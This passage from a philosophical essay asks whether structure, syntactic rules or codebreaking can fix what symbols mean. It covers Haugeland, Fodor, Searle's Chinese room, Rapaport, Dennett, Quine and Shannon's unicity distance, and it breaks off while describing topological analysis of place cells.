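Structure can sometimes determine content as well. Shea imagines adding a place cell that has never responded to any place. If it had the right links to the other cells, it would stand for a location, much as an unlabelled dot on a map stands for a particular town because of its distance and direction from London. He also points out that an accidental match can be useful. Someone could measure the line Putnam's ant traced in the sand to compare the distance between Churchill's eyes with the length of his nose. If the likeness was good, the measurements would be about right even though Churchill played no part in producing the line.

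Artiga still doubts that use of a structure marks out a distinctive kind of representation, because some very simple mechanisms pass the test. Bees, for example, can learn to associate a colour with nectar. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, bees from a nearby nest will learn to look for pink and do badly once the paint has gone. Bees that live beside a field of sunflowers will learn to look for yellow and go on doing well, because the connection between yellow and nectar lasts. Their single association therefore passes the test, although it is not much like a map.

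Shea's requirement of sensitivity probably excludes the bees' association, since nothing in the bee need respond to how strong the association is. But it allows other mechanisms that aren't much like maps either. According to one hypothesis, the brain registers that yellowness and roundness belong to the same object by making the cells for them fire in sync, and other cells detect the timing. This uses a relation between cells, but the relation always means that two features go together. Artiga therefore considers also requiring the system to perform different mathematical operations on its representations. Some animals seem to meet this requirement when they look for food they have found before. They store a view of the scene, compare it with what they see now, and move to reduce the difference.

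Artiga worries that each added requirement may explain more of the animal's success than the structure does, and that the mechanisms that meet all the requirements may have little in common. That is a reasonable doubt about whether "structural representation" is a useful category for psychology. It is less of a problem for the claim that structure contributes to content in particular cases, since the rat needs both a good match and some way of using it.

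However, animals could use the same structure in different ways. Shea notes that brain activity can settle by itself into a repeating cycle, and that a cycle of ten steps matches ten stages in the life of a perennial plant. If an animal came to use the intervals between the steps to predict when the plant would fruit, the cycle would represent the plant's life. Another animal might use an identical cycle to represent something else with ten stages.

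## Whether rules for handling symbols give them meaning

A bottle top can be a knight in chess if players move it according to the rules for a knight. Symbols in a mind or a computer may likewise get their meaning from the rules for handling them. But a knight does not have to stand for anything the way a map stands for a city. The rules determine which moves it can make, and a player could learn them without ever having heard of cavalry.

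### Machines that respect meaning

In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) calls a game of this sort a formal system. We define one by specifying its tokens, its starting position and the moves its rules allow. Nothing outside the game affects which moves are legal, and a player can always check in a finite number of steps whether a move is legal.

Two games can look different and be the same formal system. In peg solitaire, a player starts with 32 pegs on a board of 33 holes, and removes a peg by jumping another over it. Haugeland describes a game in which the player has 33 dominoes in two baskets. On each move, the player takes two dominoes from the first basket and one from the second, and puts each in the other basket. Each domino corresponds to a hole on the solitaire board, and its basket indicates whether that hole has a peg in it. Every move in one game has a counterpart in the other.

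The tokens of some formal systems also have meanings. A pupil who turns "x + 3 = 7 + 3" into "x = 7" only has to notice that the same marks appear on both sides. But if the first equation is true, so is the second. Logicians call rules truth-preserving when they lead from true statements only to other true statements. As Haugeland puts it, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". To take care of the syntax, a machine only needs parts that respond to the shapes of the tokens. Daniel Dennett uses the term "semantic engine" for a machine whose moves also make sense under an interpretation. A pocket calculator is a simple example.

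This went a long way towards solving an old problem. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reasoning is reckoning, but whether a step in reasoning is correct depends on what the thoughts mean. So it seemed that someone inside the head had to understand the thoughts and apply the rules to them, which would start the regress of readers again. A semantic engine reasons correctly without needing such a person inside it.

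However, rules preserve truth only under an interpretation, and the idea of a semantic engine assumes one. The pupil's rule would work just as well if "+" meant "times", as long as none of the numbers was zero. Calculator designers know what they want the symbols to mean and choose rules that fit that meaning.

### Sentences that nobody has to read

Fodor's hypothesis of a language of thought applies this picture to people. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, gives the example of Albert, who believes that Arthur loves Agnes. According to the hypothesis, Albert's brain contains a sentence with that meaning, in the form of some electrochemical state. The sentence has parts for Arthur, for loving and for Agnes, which also occur in Albert's other thoughts about them. So he can think an unlimited number of thoughts with a limited stock of parts, much as English speakers form new sentences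 from old words.

Suppose Albert believes that Arthur loves Agnes, and also that if Arthur loves Agnes, he will write to her. The two sentences in Albert's brain then cause a third, that Arthur will write to her. They do this because of their "shapes", Fodor's metaphor for whatever physical properties give them their effects. This would explain how a chain of physical causes can also be a good argument.

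Words mean something because people use them to say things, but Albert doesn't use the sentences in his brain that way, and has no idea what they look like. Fodor answers that these sentences can affect what Albert thinks without anyone needing to understand them. This avoids an endless series of inner readers, but it doesn't explain why one part of the sentence stands for Arthur and another for Agnes. Crane quotes Fodor admitting in 1985 that "we have, as things stand, no adequate account" of this.

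Fodor looked to causes to explain what symbols mean, as in his theory about horses and cows. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) discusses a later book in which he tries to combine computation with the view that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between brain states and the world. So even the best-known defender of the language of thought did not think the rules for handling its symbols gave them their meaning.

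### One set of rules, two subjects

A simple chip shows why he might look elsewhere. It has two input wires and one output wire, and the voltage on each is either high or low. The output is high if both inputs are high, and otherwise low. A locksmith fits the chip to a safe with two keyholes, so that a high input means someone has turned the key in one of them, and a high output opens the safe. An engineer fits an identical chip to a burglar alarm in a house with two doors. There, a low input means that a door is open, and a low output rings the bell.

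| Inputs | Output | In the safe | In the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | both keys turned, safe opens | both doors shut, bell silent |
| high, low | low | only first key turned, safe stays shut | second door open, bell rings |
| low, high | low | only second key turned, safe stays shut | first door open, bell rings |
| low, low | low | neither key turned, safe stays shut | both doors open, bell rings |

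The same chip can control a safe that opens when two keys have both been turned and a bell that rings when at least one of two doors is open. In both devices, the chip's output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high means yes, and "or" if low means yes.

A more complicated circuit would still be ambiguous. We can reinterpret any circuit built from parts for "and", "or" and "not" by swapping yes with no and "and" with "or" throughout, while leaving "not" as it is. An extra mark for February ruled out the wrong match in the ring of months, but adding parts to the circuit doesn't help because each new part also has a second reading. To find out which reading is right, we would have to follow the wires to the safe or the bell.

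Arithmetic can be reinterpreted in a similar way. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport uses the philosopher Michael Rescorla's example of a machine that doubles the number of strokes on a tape. If n strokes stand for the number n, the machine computes 2n. But some textbooks use n + 1 strokes for n, so that zero is written as one stroke. Someone then enters 3 as four strokes and gets back eight, which stand for 7, so the machine computes 2n + 1. If we use the extra stroke only for the input, the eight strokes stand for 8, and the machine computes 2n + 2.

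Rules can still be very good evidence of meaning. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as "=5=1÷" and "71÷92×", using the ten digits and five signs of arithmetic. If the characters are in a code that only shuffles their usual meanings, there are 15! = 1,307,674,368,000 possible readings. On one reading, "=5=1÷" means 9 ÷ 9 = 8, and the other strings are also false. On another, it means 1 + 1 = 2, "71÷92×" means 9 = 27 ÷ 3, and the other four strings in his example are also true. We can use this second reading to predict what the machine will print. If it starts with "7401", which means "9 − 6 =", we can expect the next character to be "×", which means 3.

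Almost anyone would rightly accept this reading, but we reach it by assuming that the strings are about arithmetic and are mostly true. Haugeland thinks that in most other cases truth isn't a sufficient test, and that we have to ask whether a machine's outputs make sense. A question is neither true nor false, for example, but "It is Springfield" is a sensible answer to a question about the capital of Illinois, and a remark about mustard isn't. To make sense, outputs also have to fit the machine's surroundings. If a machine with a camera produces a certain token whenever a rabbit runs past, we shouldn't interpret the token as a report of a flaming giraffe. This is a good test, but it depends on the machine's surroundings as well as its rules for handling symbols.

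Fodor gave a more dramatic example in 1978, in which one programmer writes a chess program and another writes a simulation of the Six-Day War. A compiler has to translate each program into machine instructions before a computer can run it, and Fodor thought it possible, though unlikely, that both would turn into exactly the same instructions. The computer would then go through the same steps whether it was playing chess or simulating the war. Rapaport discusses whether such a case involves one algorithm or two. The answer depends on whether we count procedures or purposes, since the programs share one procedure but the steps that lead to checkmate in the game may win a battle in the war.

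In practice, an engineer who found a chess program could safely ignore the possibility that it was simulating a war. A serious war simulation would have to account for fuel, weather and wounded soldiers, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if chess had a counterpart for each of them. But if that coincidence is even possible, a program's rules don't determine its subject.

### What's in a label

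Someone reading a program can probably tell whether it is about chess or war from the names the programmer chose, such as BISHOP or TANK. These names make no difference to how the computer runs the program. If we replace every occurrence of BISHOP with the same arbitrary string, the program will make the same moves.

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope their programs do. If a programmer calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, readers may assume that the program understands something. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it had anything to do with understanding. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, would have caused less excitement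 under a duller, more accurate name.

Suppose a program contains the rule "if HUNGRY(x), then SEEK(x, FOOD)", which seems to be about hunger. If we replace its names with arbitrary ones, it becomes "if G1(x), then G2(x, G3)", which could equally describe a cold person looking for a blanket or a debtor looking for a loan.

A single rule for handling symbols barely limits what they could mean, but a large number of rules might limit it much more. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport quotes a 1991 claim by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum about Cyc, an enormous database of everyday knowledge. They said that if someone renamed everything in it G001, G002 and so on, we could use our knowledge of the world to work out what each original name must have been. This is plausible. If G003 is something that people buy, cook, swallow and throw away when it smells,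 it is probably a kind of food.

Lenat and Feigenbaum took this to show that the problem of giving symbols "genuine" meaning gets easier as a database grows. But their test depends on people who already know about food, so it shows at most that such readers can work out from a large database what its writers meant by the symbols. It also doesn't answer McDermott, because we might work out that a programmer's original name for G0034 was UNDERSTAND and still think the name was a mistake.

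### Meaning as a role

Conceptual-role semantics is the view that a symbol's meaning is its role in a whole system of symbols. It is most plausible for logical words. "And" doesn't refer to anything in the world that we could point to, but someone who moves from "it is cold" and "it is wet" to "it is cold and wet", and back again, seems to know what "and" means. Even here, the role must include the difference between accepting a sentence and rejecting it. Otherwise, as with the chip, we couldn't tell "and" from "or". Some philosophers now apply the view to language models.

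Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, recommends conceptual-role semantics because it can help explain what people do. If two pedestrians each think "I am in danger of being run over", both will jump out of the way. But if Block thinks only that Ned Block is in danger, he may not jump, because he may have forgotten that he is Ned Block. To predict who will jump, we need to know how people think of the person in danger, not just who that person is.

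Block uses "narrow meaning" for the part of meaning that the two pedestrians share. "Wide meaning" also depends on who or what their thoughts refer to. He imagines a teenager on Earth and an exact duplicate of her on a distant planet that is just like ours. Each thinks "Michael Jackson struts" and buys tickets to see the Michael Jackson on her own planet. Their thoughts have the same role but are about different singers. If the singer on the distant planet can't strut and uses a stuntman, the teenager's thought is true and her duplicate's is false.

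Block thinks that whom the teenagers are thinking about depends on both their surroundings and narrow meaning, which is determined by what goes on in their heads. The word "I" works in the same way, since it has the same meaning for everyone but refers to whoever says it. This view is sensible, and it still allows conceptual role to explain a good deal, including why the two teenagers have the same fantasies.

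Rapaport goes further and claims that syntax is enough for the kind of meaning needed to understand a language. He notes that we often understand an unfamiliar thing in terms of a familiar one, which we must already understand, perhaps in terms of something else again. To avoid an infinite regress, he argues, we must understand something in its own terms, which consists of being practised at manipulating its symbols.

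Rapaport, in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, argues that a mind has direct access only to its own representations of things. When you look at a tree, your brain combines the slightly different views from your two eyes into a single image about a tenth of a second after the light arrives. If the word "tree" and that image are both in your head, the relation between them holds between two internal markers. Rapaport counts any relation among markers as syntax, so he concludes that a system with both kinds of marker can do with syntax alone what we expected semantics to do. This answers the objection that rules for handling symbols can't give them meaning because meaning relates symbols to things, and things are not symbols.

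Rapaport's example is Cassie, a computer model of a mind, built as a network of linked nodes. When Cassie is told that something is round, it adds a node for the thing, a node for roundness and a link to the word "round". If Cassie is later told that round things have curved surfaces, it adds more links, and on Rapaport's view "round" then means more to Cassie than before. He contrasts Cassie with a patient who carries a message from a doctor to a dentist. The patient can repeat every word but doesn't understand the message, because nothing in it connects with anything else the patient knows.

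This account explains well how understanding can come in degrees, but it explains less convincingly what the symbols are about. If we add an image of the tree to the word, we still have to explain what makes the image stand for the tree. The psychologist Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Rapaport accepts that Cassie cannot herself deal with the relation between "round" and round things, and that only an outside observer can say what her word denotes. His position is therefore closer to Block's than it first appears. They disagree about whether reference matters for understanding, but neither thinks that Cassie's links alone make her word refer to round things.

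### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle denied that syntax is enough for understanding. In 1980 he discussed programs, such as those of Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. A program with information about restaurants could give the same answer, and some researchers thought such a program literally understood the story.

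Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with a stock of Chinese characters and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the ones the rules specify. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the characters mean, or even that they are answers. Since he does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

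The characters in this story get their meaning from Chinese speakers, but nothing in the room understands them. The example of chess and war bears more directly on whether rules determine content, because it doesn't depend on what anyone understands. But Searle's example is a better test of Rapaport's claim that a thinker could understand a language by being good at manipulating its symbols.

Critics agreed that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but said that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the characters, and that the whole system does understand. Searle called this the systems reply. He answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and even leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

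Searle's answer to the systems reply is weaker than it looks. No single cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, so a part can lack an understanding that the whole has. If the man memorised the rules, he would contain the system, but he wouldn't necessarily understand whatever it understood. However, the system's good answers are the only reason the systems reply gives for thinking that the system understands anything.

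Rapaport argues by analogy that the man in Searle's Chinese room could understand Chinese without knowing that he does, and that the people outside could tell him so. He recalls filling in the cells of a spreadsheet on a teaching assistant's instructions, without realising that he was adding. But people and machines can add without understanding addition. The example therefore makes it plausible only that someone could answer in Chinese without realising it, which Searle had already granted.

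According to the robot reply, the program should control a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for, such as hamburgers. Searle said that this gives up the claim that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. He also thought that adding the robot wouldn't help. The man in the room might, without knowing it, receive some characters from the robot's camera and pass out others that move its legs. He would have more characters to deal with but would understand them no better.

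Searle was right that the robot reply is a concession. It adds the causes and uses that the frog and the rat have and a set of rules lacks. His claim that adding them wouldn't help relies again on the man in the room, so it has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply. Haugeland observes that a book pays no attention to what is written in it, which is one reason we attribute its opinions to the author. If a robot acted on its opinions, defended them and changed them in response to contrary evidence, it would be hard to say what more it needed for them to be its own.

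Schweizer makes a different objection in *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*. Searle relies on the contrast between Chinese, which is only shapes to him, and English, which he consciously understands. When he reads "hamburger", he can picture one. But Schweizer argues that very different causes could produce exactly the same conscious experience, so the experience doesn't determine what the word refers to any more than a set of rules does. This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness explains reference, but it doesn't show that the man in the room understands Chinese.

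### Whether syntax can do without semantics

Schweizer agrees with Searle that symbol manipulation can't produce content, but he doesn't think minds need it. A computer's rules work the same way whatever its symbols mean, so he proposes that theories of mind should describe the processing and leave meaning out. Stephen Stich had made a similar proposal in 1983, keeping the sentences in Fodor's language of thought but treating them as strings of shapes without meaning.

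Crane argues that this isn't possible, because without meaning we couldn't tell which properties of a brain state were its syntax. A brain state has many properties, such as temperature and chemical make-up, and most are not syntactic. Fodor can say that the syntactic ones are those that enable the state to play its part in reasoning and deliberate action. For instance, if someone refuses an omelette because they believe that eggs are poisonous, the syntactic properties are the ones that make this belief lead to the refusal.

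Stich could try to pick out the same properties by the behaviour they cause, without mentioning beliefs. But people can greet a friend by waving, saying hello or punching him playfully on the arm. If Stich groups these movements together as greetings, he is relying on meaning, because they have little in common except that they come from states with some of the same content.

If Stich doesn't, Crane thinks he can no longer distinguish syntax from any other pattern of causes. In the train system of south-east England, for example, an engine and at least one carriage make a "well-formed" train, and the timetable gives rules for how trains behave. We could define the 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street by its place in this system, just as Stich would define a brain state by its place among causes. But it would be absurd to say that the railway has a syntax.

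One could reply that this comparison is unfair because the timetable doesn't depend on the order of the carriages, whereas the rules of algebra depend on how an equation's parts are arranged. A yard where workers sort goods wagons according to their order would be a closer match, and saying that the yard has a syntax is less obviously absurd. Chess also seems to have tokens and rules without any meaning. Crane accepts that people can invent shapes and rules and call them a syntax. But nobody laid down rules for the brain, so scientists have to discover which of its many regularities are rules for symbols.

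Engineers can tell which voltage differences matter in a chip because its designers chose them. In a brain, a scientist might need some idea of what the activity is about before she could tell which differences belong to its form. That would make it hard to start with the form of the brain's symbols and work out their content from it.

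## What codebreaking shows about unknown symbols

Codebreakers often work out what unfamiliar symbols mean without being told. A simple cipher can have more than 10²⁶ possible keys, but a newspaper cipher puzzle usually has only one solution, because every other key produces gibberish. If the symbols in a brain also have only one reading that makes sense, a scientist with a long enough record of them could look for it, and the rival interpretations in Newman's and Putnam's arguments may not matter much in practice.

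### How much text a codebreaker needs

Claude Shannon explained why ciphers have unique solutions in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). One of his examples is a cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, which allows only 26 keys. He picked a passage at random from a book, starting partway through the word "increases", so his message began "creases to". Someone who intercepts the coded version can write out all 26 readings and estimate how likely each is as English. After three letters, "cre", "lan", "per" and "tiv" were all still plausible. After four, only "crea" and "pern" were left, and the wrong one, "pern", was more likely, with a probability of 0.63. The fifth letter turned "pern" into "pernf", which is implausible as English, so only the right reading remained.

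For ciphers in general, Shannon estimated the length at which the solution becomes unique, which he called the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D.

H(K) is the codebreaker's uncertainty about the key, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In a simple substitution cipher, the key is a fixed list that gives the replacement for each letter of the alphabet. There are 26! such lists, so if all are equally likely, H(K) is log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits.

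D is the redundancy of the language per letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. An English letter carries only about 1.5 bits on average, because the letters before it often make it easy to guess, as with the u after a q. D is the difference, 3.2 bits. Pommerening divides 88.4 by 3.2 in *Theoretical Security* and gets 27.6, so a message of about 28 letters should have only one solution.

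The formula works because a wrong key produces something close to a random string of letters. There are about 2^(4.7N) strings of N letters, but only about 2^(1.5N) are sensible English, so a random string makes sense with probability about 2^(−3.2N). With 2^88.4 keys to try, we should expect about 2^(88.4 − 3.2N) wrong keys to give sensible English. For 20 letters, this is about 22 million keys, although many differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain and so give the same reading. For 40 letters, the expected number of wrong keys is about one 830-billionth.

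These figures are rough. For the cipher with 26 keys, the formula gives 1.5 letters, while Shannon's example took five. Pommerening suggests that the formula's approximations are too inexact for such short texts. Shannon put the redundancy of English at only about 2.3 bits a letter, which would give 38 letters for simple substitution. But a short message doesn't use the whole alphabet, and so doesn't depend on the whole key. Allowing for this brought his estimate down to about 27. That agreed with experience, since there is nearly always only one solution with 30 letters, and it is usually easy to find several with 20.

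Shannon also used the unicity distance to judge disputed decipherments, such as the messages Francis Bacon supposedly hid in Shakespeare's plays. If a proposed key makes sense of a text much longer than the unicity distance, we can trust it. If the text is about that length or shorter, we should be very suspicious. By this test, Kircher's translations of a few hieroglyphs into long sentences of doctrine would have been very suspect.

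A unique solution may still be hard to find. A machine that tried a million substitution keys every second would need trillions of years to try them all. Codebreakers succeed because they can test part of a key at a time. For instance, they can guess which sign stands for "e" and check whether the signs next to it fit that guess.

### From ciphers to minds

Haugeland's machine printed strings of digits and signs in a cipher of this kind, with 15! possible keys, or about 40 bits of uncertainty. A codebreaker can rule out wrong keys because they nearly always produce false equations or no equations at all, much as the redundancy of English helps rule out wrong keys to an English message. Haugeland thinks the true reading must capture some real relation between the strings and numbers, since we can use each to learn about the other.

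For minds, we would need Haugeland's broader test of whether a system makes sense. He suggests that a system passes only if it tends to draw obvious conclusions, tends to get rid of conflicts among its beliefs, and doesn't keep doing things like offering to sell the planet Mars. Each requirement excludes some interpretations, much as English spelling excludes some keys. Haugeland admits that nobody can state the requirements precisely, so we can't calculate D for a mind or say how long a record we would need. But the requirements could well be as restrictive as spelling, since a person's beliefs about rain, umbrellas and wet shoes all have to fit together.

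This reasoning also applies to the Chinese room. Suppose we took a Chinese dictionary and an English one and gave each character the meaning of the English word in the same position. The room's answers would no longer relate to the questions. So the characters can't stand for just anything, even if the man who handles them doesn't know what they mean.

Haugeland also used arguments from cryptography in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, where he wrote that chess is not an interpreted system. In notes for a review of the book (1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy jokingly objected that José Raúl Capablanca, a future world champion, had interpreted chess at the age of three. But a child watching chess can learn only how the pieces move and how to win. If the moves had also represented a war, as in Fodor's example, Capablanca could have learned every rule without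 finding out about the war.

### Reading beliefs in a brain

In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975, reprinted in *Brainstorms*), Dennett asks whether a scientist could decipher someone's beliefs from their brain. He imagines Sam, a respected art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know they are bad and be acting out of loyalty, or his love for his son may make him think they are good. If he is being loyal, he will never admit it, so his words and actions fit both explanations. A "neurocryptographer" might find out by examining his brain. She would match brain states with the beliefs Sam expresses openly, then use those matches as a Rosetta Stone to read the beliefs he hides.

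Dennett finds this idea tempting but suspects it is incoherent. He sets out conditions that any such writing in the brain would have to meet. It must have a grammar, so that someone who has learned to read some of its sentences can read new ones. Its symbols must differ physically in ways an instrument could detect. The beliefs read from Sam's brain must be mostly consistent and fit what Sam openly believes and what everyone knows. If too many were absurd, the writing would be a curiosity, like the Lord's Prayer spelled out in freckles on a man's back, rather than a record of Sam's beliefs.

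The brain must also have some mechanism that reads the writing and uses it to control what Sam does. Codebreaking alone can't show that such a mechanism exists. Dennett cites a discussion of locusts, whose nerve signals accurately record the position of their wings. When experimenters replaced these signals with random ones, the locusts flew as well as before. They apparently made no use of the code that the experimenters could read.

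Someone who can read brain writing should also be able to write it. Suppose the neurocryptographer rewires a man called Tom to make him believe he has an older brother living in Cleveland. A friend asks for the brother's name. Tom may realise he has no brother, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother. Either way, she has not given him the belief. To do that, she would have to add many other beliefs that fit with it. Beliefs depend on one another, and this might let her decipher them, just as the dependence between letters lets a codebreaker decipher a message. But it also makes it doubtful that a single sentence in Tom's brain could be a belief about a brother regardless of what else was there.

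People also have too many beliefs for the brain to write them all down. Tom presumably believes that New York is not on the moon and that salt is not green, though he may never have thought about either. His brain could store some sentences and work out the rest when he needs them. But if the mechanism that works them out had to look up its own instructions in stored sentences, it would need another mechanism to look them up. Dennett concludes that the brain must hold at least some information in a form other than writing. Brain writing could still exist, but the neurocryptographer would miss that information if she read only the sentences.

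Even if the neurocryptographer could read every thought Sam had, she might not settle what he believed. His last thought might be that he had fathered a great artist, but he might be deceiving himself. Dennett comes to doubt whether Sam definitely had one belief rather than the other. He may be right about Sam, whom he invented to fit both explanations equally well. But a few people like Sam would not stop her from reading ordinary beliefs, such as where someone had left the car keys.

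A more serious difficulty is that the brain's code might be unsystematic. Dennett describes a row of nine light bulbs, which can be on or off in 512 patterns, enough for the numbers from 0 to 511. If we know that the bulbs show numbers in binary, but not which bulb stands for which digit, there are 9! = 362,880 possible keys, or about 18 bits of uncertainty. But an engineer could have assigned the numbers to the patterns at random, which would allow 512! possible keys, or about 3,875 bits. Someone who had learned the meaning of 500 patterns could still assign the other twelve in 479,001,600 ways. A device with the right list could use either code equally well, and the brain evidently uses some unsystematic codes for limited purposes. For such a code, the neurocryptographer could not extrapolate from the beliefs Sam admits to. She would have to work out the meaning of each state from its role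 in the whole system. If two translations fitted his behaviour equally well, Dennett thinks the content would be indeterminate.

### Readings that more text can't separate

The American philosopher W. V. Quine had made a similar claim about language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist will probably translate this as "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", since anyone pointing at a rabbit is also pointing at parts of one. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't settle the question, because the linguist would first have to translate the word for "same". Someone who thinks "gavagai" means a rabbit part can translate that word as "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that linguists could write conflicting translation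 manuals that fitted everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that there would be no fact about which manual was right.

Statistics can exclude some readings of "gavagai". Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, supposes it means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and that another word, "snark", means fur. If snark is nearly always present when gavagai is, "gavagai" probably means a rabbit. If snark is rarely present, "gavagai" probably means a meal. But suppose the speakers have only seen white rabbits. "Gavagai" might mean "white rabbit", or it might mean "rabbit" while the speakers also believe all rabbits are white. They would say the same things either way, at least until they saw a brown rabbit.

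A longer text would not always help. Suppose someone has recorded a series of coin tosses as Xs and Os, and we don't know which letter stands for heads. If we know that the coin lands heads one time in three, we can work it out from a long enough record, because the rarer letter is almost certainly heads. If the coin is fair, we can't work it out even from a million tosses. This is a simple case of a result in Shannon's paper. If two keys decrypt every text into equally likely messages, no text can change the odds between them.

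Quine's rival translations are like the two keys for the fair coin, because each makes equally good sense of whatever the speakers say. Putnam's permutations are also like the two keys, because they keep every true sentence true. The unicity distance measures how quickly we can eliminate readings that produce nonsense. Neither Quine's translations nor Putnam's permutations produce nonsense, so the unicity distance doesn't answer either argument.

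We could still prefer "rabbit" because it is simpler, or because we find it easier to imagine people with a word for rabbits. These are good reasons, but they don't come from the text. Armstrong suggests that "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" amount to the same meaning for someone who only wants to predict what the speakers will do. That is sensible for a linguist, but it doesn't answer a philosopher who wants to know what "gavagai" refers to.

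### What the codebreaker already knows

Even with the biased coin, we could work out which letter stood for heads only because we knew that the coin favoured tails. If we had known only that one side came up twice as often as the other, we could not have worked it out from a record of any length. Similarly, the D in Shannon's formula measures how predictable a message is to someone who already knows the language. His codebreaker starts with a probability for every possible message and key, and the intercepted text only changes those probabilities.

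The solution to a cipher is also just more text. A computer with a table of English letter frequencies can solve a newspaper cipher puzzle without information about what the words refer to. It replaces unfamiliar marks with familiar ones, and readers understand the result because they already know English.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, makes this point with his example of a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. He thinks it would be difficult to learn Chinese from it as a second language, and impossible to learn it as a first language. Codebreakers can do something like learning a second language this way because they already have a first language and experience of the world, and they guess what an ancient culture or an enemy government would be likely to write about. Harnad thinks that someone with no first language would do no better with the whole of Chinese literature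 than with the dictionary. He doesn't prove this, but it is hard to see where such a learner would start. Children do learn a first language without knowing another, but they hear the words while looking at and handling things.

Linear A shows what happens when codebreakers can't connect symbols to a known language. The Minoans of Crete wrote in it during the second millennium BC, and nobody knows what language it records. It shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can guess how some of its words sounded, but they can't understand most of them. When Champollion deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs, he could use his knowledge of Coptic to work out what the sounds meant.

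Armstrong imagines finding a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A. He thinks it would be almost useless by itself, but that a short text in both Linear A and English would let us read it. He contrasts the encyclopaedia with a random text of the same length. We could invent a key that turned the random text into a true description of the world, but the key would have to be enormous, because it would have to contain all the information. In a passage of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) headed *When Is One Thing Not Always the Same?*, Douglas Hofstadter asks how hard we are allowed to pull when we say we are pulling information out of a structure. The length of the key is a good measure of how hard we are pulling. If a short key lets us read a long text, most of the information must have been in the text.

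However, Armstrong is probably too pessimistic about the encyclopaedia. By his own reasoning about fur and rabbits, the pattern of words in it would be evidence of what they meant, and a reader who knew some chemistry might well recognise a table of the elements. Scholars have done something similar with real Linear A tablets, most of which are accounts. They think the word transcribed as *ku-ro* means "total", because it often comes before the sum of the numbers above it. They could work this out without knowing the Minoans' language because they knew that people who keep accounts add things up. The surviving texts are too few and too short to show how much this method could reveal, but experiments in machine translation without parallel texts suggest that it might reveal a lot if there were more text.

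A neurocryptographer would be better placed than someone studying Linear A, because she lives in the same world as Sam, can watch what he does, and can ask him about his beliefs. So the codebreaking argument gives her good reason to hope that she could read at least some of his brain's symbols if they form a system with a fairly short key, but much less reason to hope that she could do so from their form alone.

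### Meaning without a solution, and a solution without meaning

A message can have a definite meaning even if no codebreaker could discover it. Suppose a sender shifts each letter by its own random amount, using a list that only the sender and recipient have. The coded text fits every message of the same length equally well, so someone who intercepts it learns only the message's length. The recipient can decode it with the list. If the coded text means that the ship sails on Tuesday, it does so because of the list and the language that the sender and recipient share.

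A pattern can also have just one sensible reading without meaning anything. If a man's freckles happened to spell out the Lord's Prayer, the text would be far past the unicity distance, but the freckles still wouldn't mean anything.

One could reply that minds are different, because having a belief just is being best interpreted as having it. Dennett takes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to hold a similar view, that people's beliefs and intentions are whatever they must be to make sense of what they do and experience over their lives. If she is right, a unique reading would make it true that someone holds a belief, as well as revealing that they do. But the reading would have to make sense of the person's life. On Dennett's account of her view, evidence from inside the brain could not help decide what the person believed.

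## Experiments that recover content from structure without labels

Scientists have attempted something like the neurocryptographer's job, but with much simpler contents than Sam's opinion of his son's paintings. They have tried to work out which way a mouse is facing from its brain activity, which colour is which from people's judgments of similarity, and which digit a unit in an artificial neural network stands for from its connections. In each case, the method gets no labels, meaning examples that pair a state of the system under study with what it represents. The experimenters use the labels only to check the answers. But they always supply some other knowledge, such as what sort of thing the states are about, and the more they supply, the less we can conclude from a good score about what form alone reveals.

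### The shape of an arena

Scientists usually match each place cell to a location by tracking a rat while recording from its hippocampus. In *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, Curto and Itskov (2008) asked what scientists could learn about the rat's surroundings from the firing alone. They reasoned that if two cells fire within the same quarter of a second, the regions of the environment where they fire probably overlap.

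Suppose cell A fires together with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, but A never fires with C, and B never fires with D. The regions where the four cells fire must then form a ring around somewhere the rat never goes, such as a hole in the floor. If A, B and C all fire at once, their regions share a spot, so there is no hole between them. Curto and Itskov draw a dot for each cell, a line between any two cells that fire together, a filled triangle for any three that do, and so on for larger groups. They then count the holes in the figure using homology, a tool from topology, which studies shapes without regard to distance.

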